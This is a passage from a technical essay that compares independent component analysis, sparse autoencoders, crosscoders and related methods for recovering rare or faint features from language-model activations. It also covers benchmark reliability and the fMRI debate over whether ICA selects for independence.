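Division does not help in the running example, because the background already has equal variance in every direction. With n tokens in each dataset, chance alone can produce a difference in variance of up to about 2√(2d/n) in d dimensions. For a million tokens in 768 dimensions, this is 0.08, eight times the variance that A adds. According to random matrix theory, a direction starts to become recoverable when it adds half this much variance. The table compares the resulting sample sizes with the earlier estimates for finding the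 same features by kurtosis.

| Feature | Added variance | Tokens per dataset, using variance | Tokens, using kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rare but strong | 0.01 | 15 million | 590,000 |
| B: more common, faint | 0.01 | 15 million | 310 million |
| C: rare and faint | 0.0001 | 150 billion | 3 trillion |

By these rough estimates, kurtosis is better for A and comparing variances is better for B. The estimates assume perfectly matched backgrounds. If the background variance along some direction differs by 5% between the datasets, that false difference is five times as large as A's contribution, and more tokens will not remove it.

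Contrastive ICA uses fourth cumulants in place of variances. *Contrastive independent component analysis* (Wang, Maraj and Seigal, 2024) models the background as y = Az and the target as x = Az′ + Bs. The columns of A are patterns found in both datasets, and those of B occur only in the target. The algorithm first finds the patterns in the background, then estimates how strongly each one contributes to the target. It subtracts these contributions and decomposes the remainder to find B. Because each pattern has its own coefficient, the method doesn't need a single α.

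In principle, this can identify more patterns than there are dimensions. For generic patterns in 768 dimensions, Wang and colleagues' algorithm has a unique answer for up to 295,296 patterns across A and B. But a table of all the fourth cumulants would have about 15 billion distinct entries. They therefore suggest reducing the number of dimensions first, and for their plots they keep at most 30 principal components. This reduction can discard a weak source before the comparison begins.

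Small errors in subtracting a strong pattern can also hide a weak one. If a shared pattern has a fourth cumulant of 10,000, misestimating its coefficient by 0.1% leaves a remainder of 10, which is ten times A's fourth cumulant of 1.

### Comparing two versions of a model

If two versions of a model process the same text, we can compare their activations token by token, which can cancel much more of the background than comparing covariances. Suppose C exists only in the newer version, and the background readings along its direction have a correlation of 0.99 between versions. Their difference has a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of 0.14. C's amplitude of 1 is then seven standard deviations, large enough to identify most of its active tokens. This requires the two versions to represent shared features along nearly the same directions, which is more likely if one was fine-tuned from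 the other.

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary for this kind of comparison. It encodes both activation vectors together and reconstructs each with its own set of decoder directions. If a latent's decoder vector is long for one version and close to zero for the other, researchers may interpret the latent as a feature that exists only in the first.

Delisle and Tan show how much this interpretation can depend on the sparsity penalty. They trained crosscoders on an intermediate checkpoint and the final checkpoint of Pythia 1.4B, and called a latent exclusive if more than 90% of the combined length of its two decoder vectors belonged to one checkpoint. With the weakest L1 penalty on the sum of the two lengths, 13.4% of latents were exclusive to the intermediate checkpoint and 0.6% to the final one. Tripling the penalty reduced these figures to 0.15% and 0.08%. No latents were exclusive when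 the penalty instead applied to the length of the two vectors concatenated, or in TopK crosscoders.

Penalizing the sum of the decoder lengths pushes small contributions to exactly zero much more strongly than penalizing their joint length. Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1 for the first checkpoint and a small length ε for the second. The sum is 1 + ε, while the joint length is √(1 + ε²), or about 1 + ε²/2. Under the sum penalty, a feature that is only fainter in one checkpoint can therefore look absent. To check an apparently new feature, we can fit its direction separately in each checkpoint and compare its strength on the same tokens.

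Delisle and Tan trained these crosscoders on only about three million tokens, and the figures for exclusive latents come from one random seed. A feature as prevalent as A would have been active on about 300 of those tokens, so their tests do not establish how well crosscoders find rare changes.

### When labels are available

If we know which concept we want, we can train a supervised probe, a classifier that learns to detect the concept from labelled activations. The simplest probe averages the activations of labelled examples and subtracts the background mean. For A, ten active tokens give a direction about 41 degrees from A's true direction. Even so, a new active token scores about 7.5 standard deviations above the background. A threshold of 4.5 standard deviations would catch almost all of A's hundred active tokens in a million, with about three false alarms.

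Labels don't solve the problem of faintness, since even C's exact direction is not enough to pick out its active tokens.

An SAE could help most with features of intermediate strength when labels are scarce. For a feature of amplitude 4, a probe built from ten examples gives an average score of about 1.7 on new active tokens. If an SAE already has a latent in the right direction, the latent's reading averages about 4. Ten examples should also be enough to pick this latent out of 16,384, since few unrelated latents would average above 1.5 on them.

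In practice, SAEs have not consistently helped. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes, including on tasks with scarce or imbalanced labels. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a pool of ordinary probes did not reliably improve results. The missing and absorbed features described earlier may partly explain this, because an SAE can help only if it has a suitable latent.

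The Bias in Bios results also favour using labels directly when they exist. Muhamed and colleagues used labels from a balanced set of biographies to choose which SAE latents to remove, but a classifier trained directly on balanced labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, higher than any of the SAE methods. The case for an SAE is stronger when nobody knows in advance what to label.

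## Both methods run on the same language-model activations

An early comparison of ICA with SAEs on language-model activations used ICA only as a baseline. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on activations from two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They asked whether SAE latents were easier to explain than ICA components, principal components, random directions or single coordinates of the activation vector. Some later papers cite this work as Huben and colleagues.

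They scored each direction automatically. GPT-4 read five fragments of text on which the direction was highly active and wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the direction's activity on five more highly active fragments and five random ones. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

SAE latents scored highest, and ICA was the best of the alternatives. The gap narrowed with depth, until the SAE was only about as good as ICA by layer 4 and barely better than the baselines in the final layer. An SAE latent is inactive on most tokens, while an ICA component has a score on all of them, so Cunningham and colleagues also tried counting only the strongest few ICA components on each token. This narrowed the gap only slightly.

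The main advantage SAEs should have for rare features is that they can learn more directions than the activations have dimensions. The experiment did not test this advantage. The SAEs in the main comparison had only twice as many latents as dimensions, and dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well.

The scoring also excluded very rare features. It used 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens each and skipped any direction whose activity varied in fewer than 20 fragments. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about three times in those 3.2 million tokens, so even a perfect latent for it would not be scored.

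### Getting FastICA to converge

Cunningham and colleagues fitted ICA to only about 4 million residual-stream activations because it converged slowly, while their SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million. Liu and Han argue that standard ICA software, which works poorly on these activations, has led researchers to underestimate the method. They collected a million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and made three changes to FastICA.

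The first change divides every activation vector by its length, which limits the influence of massive activations. The second relaxes the rule for accepting a fit. FastICA normally stops only when every component's direction has settled, so a few components that keep oscillating can make a whole layer fail. When that happens, Liu and Han still accept the layer if at least 95% of its components have settled, and they flag the rest as unstable. The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed.

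| Input to FastICA | All components settled | All settled, or at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 2 | 6 |
| Activations divided by their length | 8 | 10 |

But convergence is weak evidence that the components are real. When Liu and Han fitted only 1,000 normalised activations, 9 of the 12 layers passed the strict rule, one more than with a million. A thousand points in 768 dimensions can't reliably determine 768 directions, so FastICA can converge just as well on chance patterns in the sample.

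The third change is for layers that still fail. Liu and Han repeatedly halve the number of components and refit until the layer passes or only 16 components remain. This could lose weak features, because FastICA software normally keeps only the largest principal components. The step seems to have affected Gemma heavily. In a random sample of Gemma components, all 47 from the residual stream have index numbers below 900, although a full basis would have 2,304 components. Most layers must therefore have ended up with at most half the full number.

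### What the components respond to

In all three models, ICA directions had higher excess kurtosis than the decoder directions of public SAEs, which had higher excess kurtosis than random directions. The gap between ICA and the SAEs is partly expected, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The comparison also favours ICA because it uses ICA's read directions, which cancel interference from other components, but the SAEs' write directions, which don't. The gap between the SAEs and random directions is more informative, since SAE training doesn't reward kurtosis. It suggests that many of the directions useful for sparse reconstruction are also non-Gaussian.

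To check whether people could interpret the components, Liu and Han sampled 50 settled components from each model. An annotator read each component's strongest examples, proposed a label, and tested it on new sentences written to activate the component or leave it inactive. Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested those 127 on further sentences and judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported.

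These are good results, but the study did not put SAE latents or random directions through the same procedure, so we can't tell how much better ICA did than either alternative. Six of the eight unlabeled components had excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. We should expect some components like these, because FastICA has to fill its basis even after it runs out of strongly non-Gaussian directions.

Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text each component needs. They shortened the text before a strongly active token and found the shortest piece that still left the component among the 15 strongest. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50.

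| Component's label | Model | Average context needed, in tokens | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "after" | GPT-2 Small | 1.0 | 298 |
| The word "data" | Gemma 2 2B | 1.0 | 234 |
| Gaming language | GPT-2 Small | 3.2 | 31 |
| Immigration policy | Gemma 2 2B | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Cryptography and computer security | Gemma 2 2B | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Accusations of bad behaviour | Gemma 2 2B | 4.6 | 4.3 |

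Sorting these components by kurtosis to look for rare concepts would turn up ordinary words first. We can estimate how rare two of the components are from their published scores. ICA scores have unit variance, so an on/off feature with prevalence p and score a has an excess kurtosis of about pa⁴, and dividing the kurtosis by a⁴ gives an estimate of p. The "after" component scores about 22.5 in magnitude on that word, so its estimated prevalence is about one token in 860. The gaming component scores 16 to 21 on test sentences about games, so its estimated prevalence is between one token in 2,300 and one in 6,900.

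So the gaming component appears to be several times rarer than "after", though its kurtosis is only about a tenth as high. "After" accounts for more than half of the variance along its direction, while gaming accounts for about a tenth. These estimates are rough because they treat each feature as on or off and assume the test sentences are typical. But they suggest ICA can find a feature active on a few hundred tokens in a million if the feature is strong.

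One Qwen component has an excess kurtosis of 184 and the tentative label "Memorized string in code snippet". Repeated text, like the copyright notice in the earlier example, may explain this component. In 2,048 dimensions, about 44 nearly identical vectors among a million would be enough to produce that kurtosis.

Cunningham and colleagues had already found a weak correlation between a feature's kurtosis and its interpretability score, which they give as 0.24 in their text and 0.15 in a table. Liu and Han suggest the two are linked because high-kurtosis components respond to short patterns, which are easy to recognise in a list of examples. If so, both automated scores and human labels favour local features over rare ones that depend on a long context.

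### Probing and intervention

Liu and Han also compared the methods on two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE benchmarks. One of them, sparse probing, measures how well a few features can classify texts. For a class such as world news, it averages each feature's activity over a text, selects the k features that differ most between the class and other texts, and trains a classifier on them. ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA. On one Gemma layer, it also beat smaller Matryoshka SAEs, so a small dictionary alone doesn't explain ICA's performance.

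Targeted probe perturbation measures whether an intervention is selective. It trains a classifier for each class, sets the N features most associated with one class to zero, and checks whether that class's classifier is damaged more than the others. ICA did better than public SAEs when N was small or moderate, but SAEs caught up or overtook it when N was large. The size of the basis helps explain this. GPT-2 Small has 768 ICA components, which count as 1,536 features because the benchmark treats positive and negative scores separately. Removing 500 features therefore removes about a third of the ICA features, but less than 2% of the latents in the SAE used for comparison.

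The reliability of these results depends on the benchmarks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin reran SAEBench tests on a fixed SAE with different random seeds. He also ran versions of the tests on synthetic data, where he could compare each SAE's score with how well it recovered the true features.

Targeted probe perturbation performed poorly as a test. With N = 50, the average score was 0.094, but a difference between two single runs was reliable only if it was at least 0.083. On synthetic data with N = 10, the score had almost no correlation with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. With N = 500, scores fell as SAEs trained longer. ICA's lead at small N is therefore weak evidence that its components are better, and the SAEs' recovery at large N is no stronger as evidence for theirs. Liu and Han cite these problems and advise against relying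 on the test alone.

Sparse probing was much more repeatable and generally tracked how well an SAE's directions matched the true features, but it saturates. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Methods with similar probing scores may therefore differ greatly in how well they recover features. Chanin also cites a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that SAEs with random features can match trained ones on sparse probing, so matching a public SAE on this test is only weak evidence that ICA recovers features well.

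Chanin tested only SAEs, so the size of these problems could differ for ICA.

### How far the directions agree

For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the closest decoder direction in a public SAE for the same layer, using the absolute cosine between write directions. Most components had a moderate match throughout each model. The table gives the lowest, median and highest cosine among examples from the annotated sample.

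| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The lowest values amount to no match. The GPT-2 SAE has close to 30,000 latents, if not more, and the closest of 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with a given component. In the three lowest examples, the nearest SAE latent was also inactive on the token where the ICA component was strongest.

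Two directions with a moderate cosine can detect more similar things than the cosine suggests. The component for "after", GPT-2's median example, is 64 degrees from the nearest SAE latent, yet that latent was the SAE's most active on the component's top token. The SAE may have split one ICA component among several latents. If a component were an equal mixture of five orthogonal latents, its cosine with each would be 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues saw this kind of splitting in their own dictionaries, which had separate latents for apostrophes in words such as "I'll" and "don't". Errors in ICA's write directions would also lower the cosine, and the published comparison can't separate the two explanations.

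The two methods also produce different patterns of activity. In a sentence about a bank, several ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while SAE latents mostly peaked on a single token or a short span.

For rare features, it would be more useful to start from each SAE latent and look for a matching ICA component. Liu and Han report only the reverse, starting from each ICA component and looking for a matching latent. A GPT-2 layer has at most 768 components for nearly 30,000 latents, so most latents can't have a component of their own. On their project website, Liu and Han propose a future project that would combine ICA's compact basis with an overcomplete sparse dictionary.

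### Why the experiments say little about rare features

The limit on the number of components is severe for rare features, because common words, punctuation and position also take up places in the basis. More than a third of the components in the human audit responded mainly to particular words.

A million activations is also a small sample for finding rare features. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about once, and ICA could not distinguish it from a component built around an accidental token. Even 100 occurrences may be too few. By the earlier kurtosis estimate, a feature with A's amplitude needs about 59 active tokens in GPT-2's 768 dimensions but about 420 in Qwen's 2,048. Liu and Han also use the log-cosh contrast, which, as explained earlier, could miss A even in GPT-2.

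Dividing each activation vector by its length removes some of the evidence for strong rare features, because a strong feature lengthens the vector that contains it. In the 768-dimensional example, ignoring the effect of later whitening, this normalisation reduces A's amplitude from 10 to about 9.4. An amplitude of 50 would fall to about 24, and the feature's fourth cumulant would shrink by a factor of about 18. No feature's amplitude could exceed about 28, the typical length of a background vector.

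None of the published comparisons breaks down its results by prevalence, so the benchmarks don't fill the gap. Sparse probing also weakens brief events when it averages over a text. If a feature stands 20 standard deviations above the background on one token of a 100-token text, it stands only 2 standard deviations above the background in the average, assuming that the background is independent between tokens. Rarity was a problem even in a synthetic benchmark on removing spurious correlations, where Chanin had to leave out all but the 4,096 most prevalent features because the others fired too rarely to provide enough examples for the test.

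A direct test would fit both methods to the same activations, take concepts whose frequency in the text is known, and plot how often each method recovers a concept against the concept's frequency and amplitude. Until someone does this, the case that SAEs are better for rare features rests mainly on their having more directions and more training tokens.

### A dictionary built from individual activations

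A third method needs about as little data as ICA but has no limit on the number of directions. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build a dictionary from a model's own activation vectors. They try to reconstruct each new activation from a few existing entries, using matching pursuit to choose the entries one at a time. If the squared error is above a threshold, they add the activation itself to the dictionary.

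ITDA could therefore represent a rare feature after it appears once. This works best if the feature dominates the vector. In the running example, a token with a feature of amplitude 50 would be easy to notice because its squared length is about 3,300, compared with about 768 for the background. Its vector would also be within about 29 degrees of the feature's direction.

The same procedure would work poorly for A. As with the starting vectors for FastICA, most of an active token's length comes from the background, and choosing tokens by length selects far more background tokens than active ones.

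Each ITDA entry corresponds to a particular token in a particular text, which gives it a ready-made label. The label can be misleading because the entry contains everything active on that token. One entry for Llama 3.1 70B came from the word "a", but the inputs that activated it most strongly were about helping students with homework.

Leask and colleagues report that ITDA takes about 1% of the training time and data of an SAE. On GPT-2 Small, a dictionary took an average of eight minutes to build, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. This efficiency let them build dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a single consumer graphics card, with activations collected separately.

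The saving usually comes with worse reconstruction. On Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B it did substantially worse than the available SAEs, and Leask and colleagues don't generally recommend replacing public SAEs with it. ICA consistently beat ITDA in Liu and Han's sparse-probing tests, but those tests used broad classes of text and did not measure whether ITDA kept a feature that occurred only once.

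## Where the analogy between source separation and activations fails

Results about signals apply to language models only by analogy. Finding a rare or faint feature in activations is like finding a weak source in a recording. If the two problems are the same, the limits of source separation also apply to interpretability methods.

Separating mixed sources and finding features in activations are the same problem under some conditions. Real activations violate most of these conditions, and each violation changes which lessons from ICA still apply.

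### One likelihood behind both methods

Olshausen's *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (1996) showed that ICA and sparse coding solve the same maximum-likelihood problem with different simplifications. Sparse coding predates the SAE and also learns a dictionary, but it finds the coefficients for each input by optimisation instead of using an encoder.

Start with x = As + n, where the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every coordinate. Suppose the sources are independent, each with a probability density proportional to exp(−βS(sᵢ)), where S is a penalty on large values. Taking the logarithm of the joint probability of x and s gives

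−2σ² log P(x, s | A) = ‖x − As‖² + λΣS(sᵢ) + constant, with λ = 2σ²β.

If S(s) = |s|, this is the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty. The penalty therefore has a statistical meaning, and λ should be larger when there is more noise or when the sources are usually closer to zero.

Maximum likelihood chooses the A that makes the data most probable. The probability of x includes every combination of source values that could have produced it:

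P(x | A) = ∫ P(x | s, A) P(s) ds.

This integral is too expensive to compute in general. Sparse coding replaces it with the largest value of the integrand, which comes from the single best s. ICA assumes instead that A is square and invertible and that there is no noise, so only s = A⁻¹x can produce x. With W = A⁻¹, whose rows are the read directions wᵢ, the result is

log P(x | A) = −βΣS(wᵢ · x) + log|det W| + constant.

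Infomax, an ICA algorithm that Bell and Sejnowski published in 1995, maximises the average of this quantity. On whitened data with an orthogonal W, the determinant term is constant, so ICA minimises the average sparsity penalty on its outputs. For heavy-tailed sources, FastICA with the log-cosh contrast does the same with S(s) = log cosh(s).

If two equally rare on/off sources are scaled to unit variance, an even mixture of them has half the excess kurtosis of either source and an average absolute value about 41% higher. Maximising kurtosis and minimising an L1 penalty therefore select the same two axes in this case.

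Even with these simplifications, sparse coding differs from independent component analysis. In independent component analysis, a determinant term stops W from shrinking to zero. Sparse coding loses this term because it keeps only the largest value of the integrand, so it has to fix the lengths of its dictionary directions, a step Olshausen calls "rather ad hoc".

If activations met these conditions, ICA and SAEs should find mostly the same directions. Liu and Han found a median cosine of about 0.43 between ICA components and their nearest SAE latents, which suggests that the conditions don't all hold, although errors in ICA's write directions may partly explain why the cosine is low.

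### More features than dimensions

Infomax extends easily to fewer outputs than inputs, but not to more. Olshausen notes that if there are more outputs than dimensions, the extra ones drop out. Superposition, which involves more features than dimensions, therefore violates the most basic condition of the equivalence.

ICA uses the same read directions for every token, so each direction would have to cancel all the other features that are ever active. This is true even when the features active on any one token are far fewer than the dimensions, such as 50 features in 768 dimensions.

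Le, Karpenko and colleagues, in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, proposed a method between ICA and an SAE. Standard ICA requires WWᵀ = I, which is impossible when W has more rows than columns. Reconstruction ICA replaces this requirement with a penalty and minimises

λ · average of ‖WᵀWx − x‖² + total of g(wⱼ · x),

where g is a sparsity penalty such as log cosh. On whitened data, the average reconstruction error equals ‖WᵀW − I‖², the sum of the squared differences between WᵀW and the identity matrix. As λ grows, the penalty becomes the usual orthogonality constraint, so the method reduces to ordinary ICA if there are no more outputs than dimensions. It is also an autoencoder with a linear activation function, no biases, and the same weights in its encoder and decoder.

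This method can learn more directions than the data has dimensions. On 20,000 image patches of 16 by 16 pixels, Le and colleagues used it to learn six times as many features as dimensions in about an hour, compared with two days for an earlier overcomplete version of ICA. It also worked when they had whitened the data only approximately.

But adding directions does not guarantee that features are separated. Suppose W has 16,384 rows of equal length in 768 dimensions and reconstructs every input exactly. Each row then has a squared length of 768/16,384, or 0.047. When only one feature is active and one row points exactly along it, that row supplies 4.7% of the reconstruction and the other rows supply the rest. The outputs can't be independent either, because all 16,384 are linear functions of the same 768 numbers. Le and colleagues also warn that some rows may shrink to zero, since 768 rows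 are enough for exact reconstruction, and they constrain row length to prevent this.

An SAE avoids this problem by thresholding. With directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in a plane, an input of length 1 along the first direction gives readings of 1, 0.5 and −0.5. A linear code keeps all three, while a ReLU with a threshold slightly above 0.5 keeps only the first. The threshold, more than the number of directions, lets a dictionary exceed ICA's limit.

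### Features that occur together

Features in text are not independent, but this may matter less when they are rare. Two features that are each active on 1% of tokens and never occur together are dependent, but if they were independent, they would still occur together on only 0.01% of tokens. Independence is therefore a reasonable approximation for most pairs of unrelated features.

The analogy is a poor one for hierarchical features. Suppose 1% of texts are about pets and half of those are about dogs, with every amplitude equal to 1 and no noise. The "pet" and "dog" features have a correlation of about 0.71, so ICA can't return both, because its outputs must be uncorrelated. But the same data can be described with two other sources, "pet but not dog" and "dog", whose correlation is only about −0.005. If a_pet and a_dog are the write directions of the original features, these sources have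 write directions a_pet and a_pet + a_dog. Both sources are rare and strongly non-Gaussian, so ICA will settle very near them.

That is the same result as absorption in an SAE, but we can correct it in an SAE by using more latents and a higher L0, which let a "pet" latent fire together with the "dog" latent. ICA components can't be correlated at any sample size.

Castella, Rafi and colleagues (2013) consider a related case in *Separation of instantaneous mixtures of a particular set of dependent sources*. Two sources share a magnitude but differ randomly in sign, so that s₁ = a and s₂ = εa, where ε is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The mixture (s₁ + s₂)/√2 equals √2a half the time and zero otherwise. If a has excess kurtosis κ, the mixture's is 2κ + 3, which is higher. ICA by maximising kurtosis will therefore prefer the sum and the difference, which are never active together, to the true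 sources, just as it prefers "dog" and "pet but not dog". The paper states instead that maximising kurtosis recovers the true sources when κ is above 2, which would include rare features because their kurtosis is much higher, but its formula omits a factor of six from the cross term.

Checking pairs of outputs does not show whether the whole set is independent. Castella and colleagues take three independent sources with values of +1 or −1 and add a fourth equal to their product. Any two of the four are independent, but all four together are not. The mixture (s₁ − s₂ − s₃ − s₄)/2 also takes only the values +1 and −1, so ICA can't distinguish it from a real source. Similarly, a lack of correlation between SAE latents is weak evidence that each latent is a single feature.

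Sparse coding also assumes independence, since its likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the individual sources. Olshausen suggests changing this part of the model to describe which coefficients tend to occur together. Castella and colleagues propose estimating which samples have independent sources and fitting ICA only to those. To separate the features for pets and dogs, both approaches still need some texts in which the features occur separately.

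### A background made of other features

Noise in a recording is usually unrelated to what the speakers are saying, but much of the background in an activation vector consists of other features, so its size and direction change with the text.

A Gaussian approximation can still work if many unrelated features contribute small amounts, but the variance of their sum depends on how many are active. Suppose every feature has amplitude 10 and a random direction in 768 dimensions. Their combined leak into another feature's reading has a standard deviation of about 1.6 when 20 features are active and about 5.1 when 200 are. A threshold of 5 then gives a false alarm on about 0.1% of tokens with 20 active features and 16% of tokens with 200. If the two kinds of token are equally common, this variation alone gives every direction an excess kurtosis of about 2, twice what feature A adds in the running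 example.

Interference can also be mistaken for a particular feature. Suppose another feature with amplitude 30 has a cosine of 0.3 with A's direction. Whenever it is active, it produces a reading of 9 along that direction, close to the 10 that A produces. If it is ten times as common as A, it causes most of the high readings along A's direction, and collecting more tokens will not change that.

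However, interference is easier to remove than noise, because a dictionary can learn the features that cause it. This matters most for feature C, whose amplitude of 1 is too small to detect against a Gaussian background with a standard deviation of 1. If that background consisted entirely of other sparse features, a dictionary that accounted for 99% of its variance would reduce its standard deviation to 0.1, a tenth of C's amplitude.

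Current SAEs are well short of this. The TopK SAEs in the whitening experiment explained about 84% of the variance. If the remaining 16% were spread evenly over all directions, it would have a standard deviation of 0.4 along each, and C would stand only 2.5 standard deviations above it. The dictionary would also have to avoid using its other latents to reconstruct C. So C may be recoverable from real activations in principle, but only after the dictionary has recovered most of the other features along C's direction.

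### Strength and rarity

Without noise, whitening makes a source's strength irrelevant to ICA. An SAE's squared error, however, weights features by energy, so A and B count equally. If B's amplitude were 1.5 instead of 1, B would count 2.25 times as much as A in the squared error, while A's fourth cumulant would be about 20 times B's.

This contrast is smaller in practice, because noise makes strength matter to ICA as well. It also depends partly on the choice of loss. The likelihood above leads to plain squared error only if the noise has the same variance in every direction, so training an SAE with plain squared error amounts to assuming equal noise. If the variance differs, the likelihood divides each squared error by the noise variance along its axis, and features along axes with less noise count for more.

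The likelihood also suggests how much rarity should count. Olshausen proposes giving each coefficient its own prior and learning it from the data. For an on/off feature with prevalence p, a suitable prior charges each activation

2σ² ln((1 − p)/p).

Representing the feature on a typical active token is worthwhile only if a² exceeds this penalty. With σ = 1, the minimum amplitude is about 3.0 for a feature that occurs on 1% of tokens, 4.3 for one that occurs on 0.01%, and 5.3 for one that occurs on one in a million. Rarer features need to be stronger because a high reading is more likely to be a false alarm, but the minimum rises slowly. A is well above its minimum, while B and C are below theirs.

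ICA averages over the whole dataset instead of detecting B on each token. With a perfectly Gaussian background, it could therefore find B's direction from roughly 310 million tokens, by the earlier estimate, even though it could never identify most of the tokens on which B is active. An SAE whose penalty sets a minimum amplitude above 1 will not represent B, however much data it is trained on. ICA therefore has an advantage in principle for faint but fairly common features, but real backgrounds probably remove most of it because their kurtosis doesn't disappear with more data.

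### Reading a feature with one filter

Ordinary ICA recovers each source with its own fixed linear filter, which is the same for every sample. When dictionary directions overlap and outnumber the dimensions, the best filter for a feature depends on which other features are active.

The earlier example with directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees shows why. If the first and third features are active, the filter (1, 0) gives the amplitude of the first. If the first and second are active, the correct filter is (1, −1), because it cancels the second. For the point (2, 1), these filters give 2 and 1, and each answer is right if the corresponding pair is active. No single filter can cancel both of the other features. The filter (1, −1) also doubles the noise variance, so it is best used only when the second feature is active.

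In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) model the visual cortex using a dictionary of overlapping directions. Because the directions overlap, the model activates only those needed for a given image, so its response is no longer a linear function of the input. They suggest that this could explain weak nonlinearities in the responses of some cortical cells.

An SAE only partly follows this model. It has a threshold, but its encoder uses one fixed direction per latent, so it can't change filters when an overlapping feature becomes active. A fixed direction is often good enough for strong features, as the logistic regression classifiers in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark showed. But interference in that benchmark had a standard deviation of about a fifth of a typical amplitude, so a feature five times fainter would be no larger than the interference.

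Recovering such a feature would require estimating the stronger features first and subtracting them. Matching pursuit works roughly this way, but it learned a poor dictionary in the same benchmark. It may therefore be safer to learn the dictionary with a simple encoder and only then use a more thorough search.

### Whether there is a true list of features

A recording of four people has four speakers whether or not an algorithm finds them, but nobody has established that a language model has a definite list of features. Peng and colleagues postulate that features exist, then derive predictions from that postulate. They acknowledge that readers could see their uniqueness theorem as so strong that it counts against the postulate, since SAEs trained in different ways learn different features.

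Peng and colleagues argue for a definite list of features by considering what happens when features occur apart. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could invent the word "sidewalktree" and save a word in each description. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word meaning "no sidewalk", which would cancel the saving. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work in more situations. Peng and colleagues compare this with Swadesh lists, which contain concepts such as "river", "red" and "to drink" that have words in essentially every language.

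The argument is weaker for rare features. Two common properties will occur apart many times in a large dataset, but two rare ones may occur apart only a few times or never. The data then give little reason to prefer separate features to a combined one. Audio recordings have the same problem in a milder form, since a choir could count as one source or forty depending on whether the singers ever sing separately.

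Without a true list of features, we also can't measure residual bias. A latent could reappear in other SAEs, predict labels and have a specific effect when researchers remove it, yet be a stable mixture of two features.

### The brain-imaging dispute

Neuroscientists have already argued over whether ICA's success shows that the sources are independent. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in many small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers treat the scans as a sum of spatial maps, each with its own time course, and usually apply ICA across voxels. Voxels therefore correspond to tokens, and time points to the dimensions of an activation vector.

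Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, argued that the two most common algorithms, Infomax and FastICA, work on brain scans because the maps they recover are sparse. They built artificial maps on a 100-by-100 grid. Each map had a rectangular active area with an average value of 2 and a background with an average of −1. They controlled how much the active areas overlapped by moving one rectangle. The maps were independent when the fraction of the grid in the overlap equalled the product of the fractions covered by each area, for example 3% for areas covering 15% and 20%.

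In one version, Infomax and FastICA both failed on these independent maps but succeeded when the rectangles didn't overlap, which made the maps dependent. A more flexible ICA algorithm, which also learned the distribution of each source, did better on the independent maps. When the rectangles covered only 4% and 5% of the grid, Infomax and FastICA succeeded however much the rectangles overlapped.

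Daubechies and colleagues then scanned three people who watched two flashing wedges, each covering a third of a disk. They chose one arrangement of the wedges to make the resulting brain maps approximately independent within the region that responded to the disk. ICA did not recover the maps noticeably better in that arrangement. It usually improved when they analysed a larger part of the brain, where the active areas made up a smaller fraction of the total.

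In *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied that changing the size of a rectangle also changes the distribution of the source. The medium and large rectangles gave distributions with two peaks and an excess kurtosis near zero, while the standard algorithms assume one peak and heavy tails. They repeated the simulation with independent sources and random mixing matrices, and added a rectangle large enough to maximise kurtosis. The stated distributions imply that this rectangle covers about 95% of the grid. The table gives separation errors, where zero means perfect separation and values below 0.1 are good.

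| Active share of the grid | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, standard setting | Flexible ICA algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 5% | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 15% and 20% | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 48% and 50% | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| About 95% | 5.6 and 5.6 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The standard algorithms did best when almost the entire grid was active, so they don't need a small active area. But the maps in the last row are sparse in another sense, because their inactive cells are rare. Calhoun and colleagues similarly note that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero. ICA treats a feature that is on 95% of the time much like one that is off 95% of the time.

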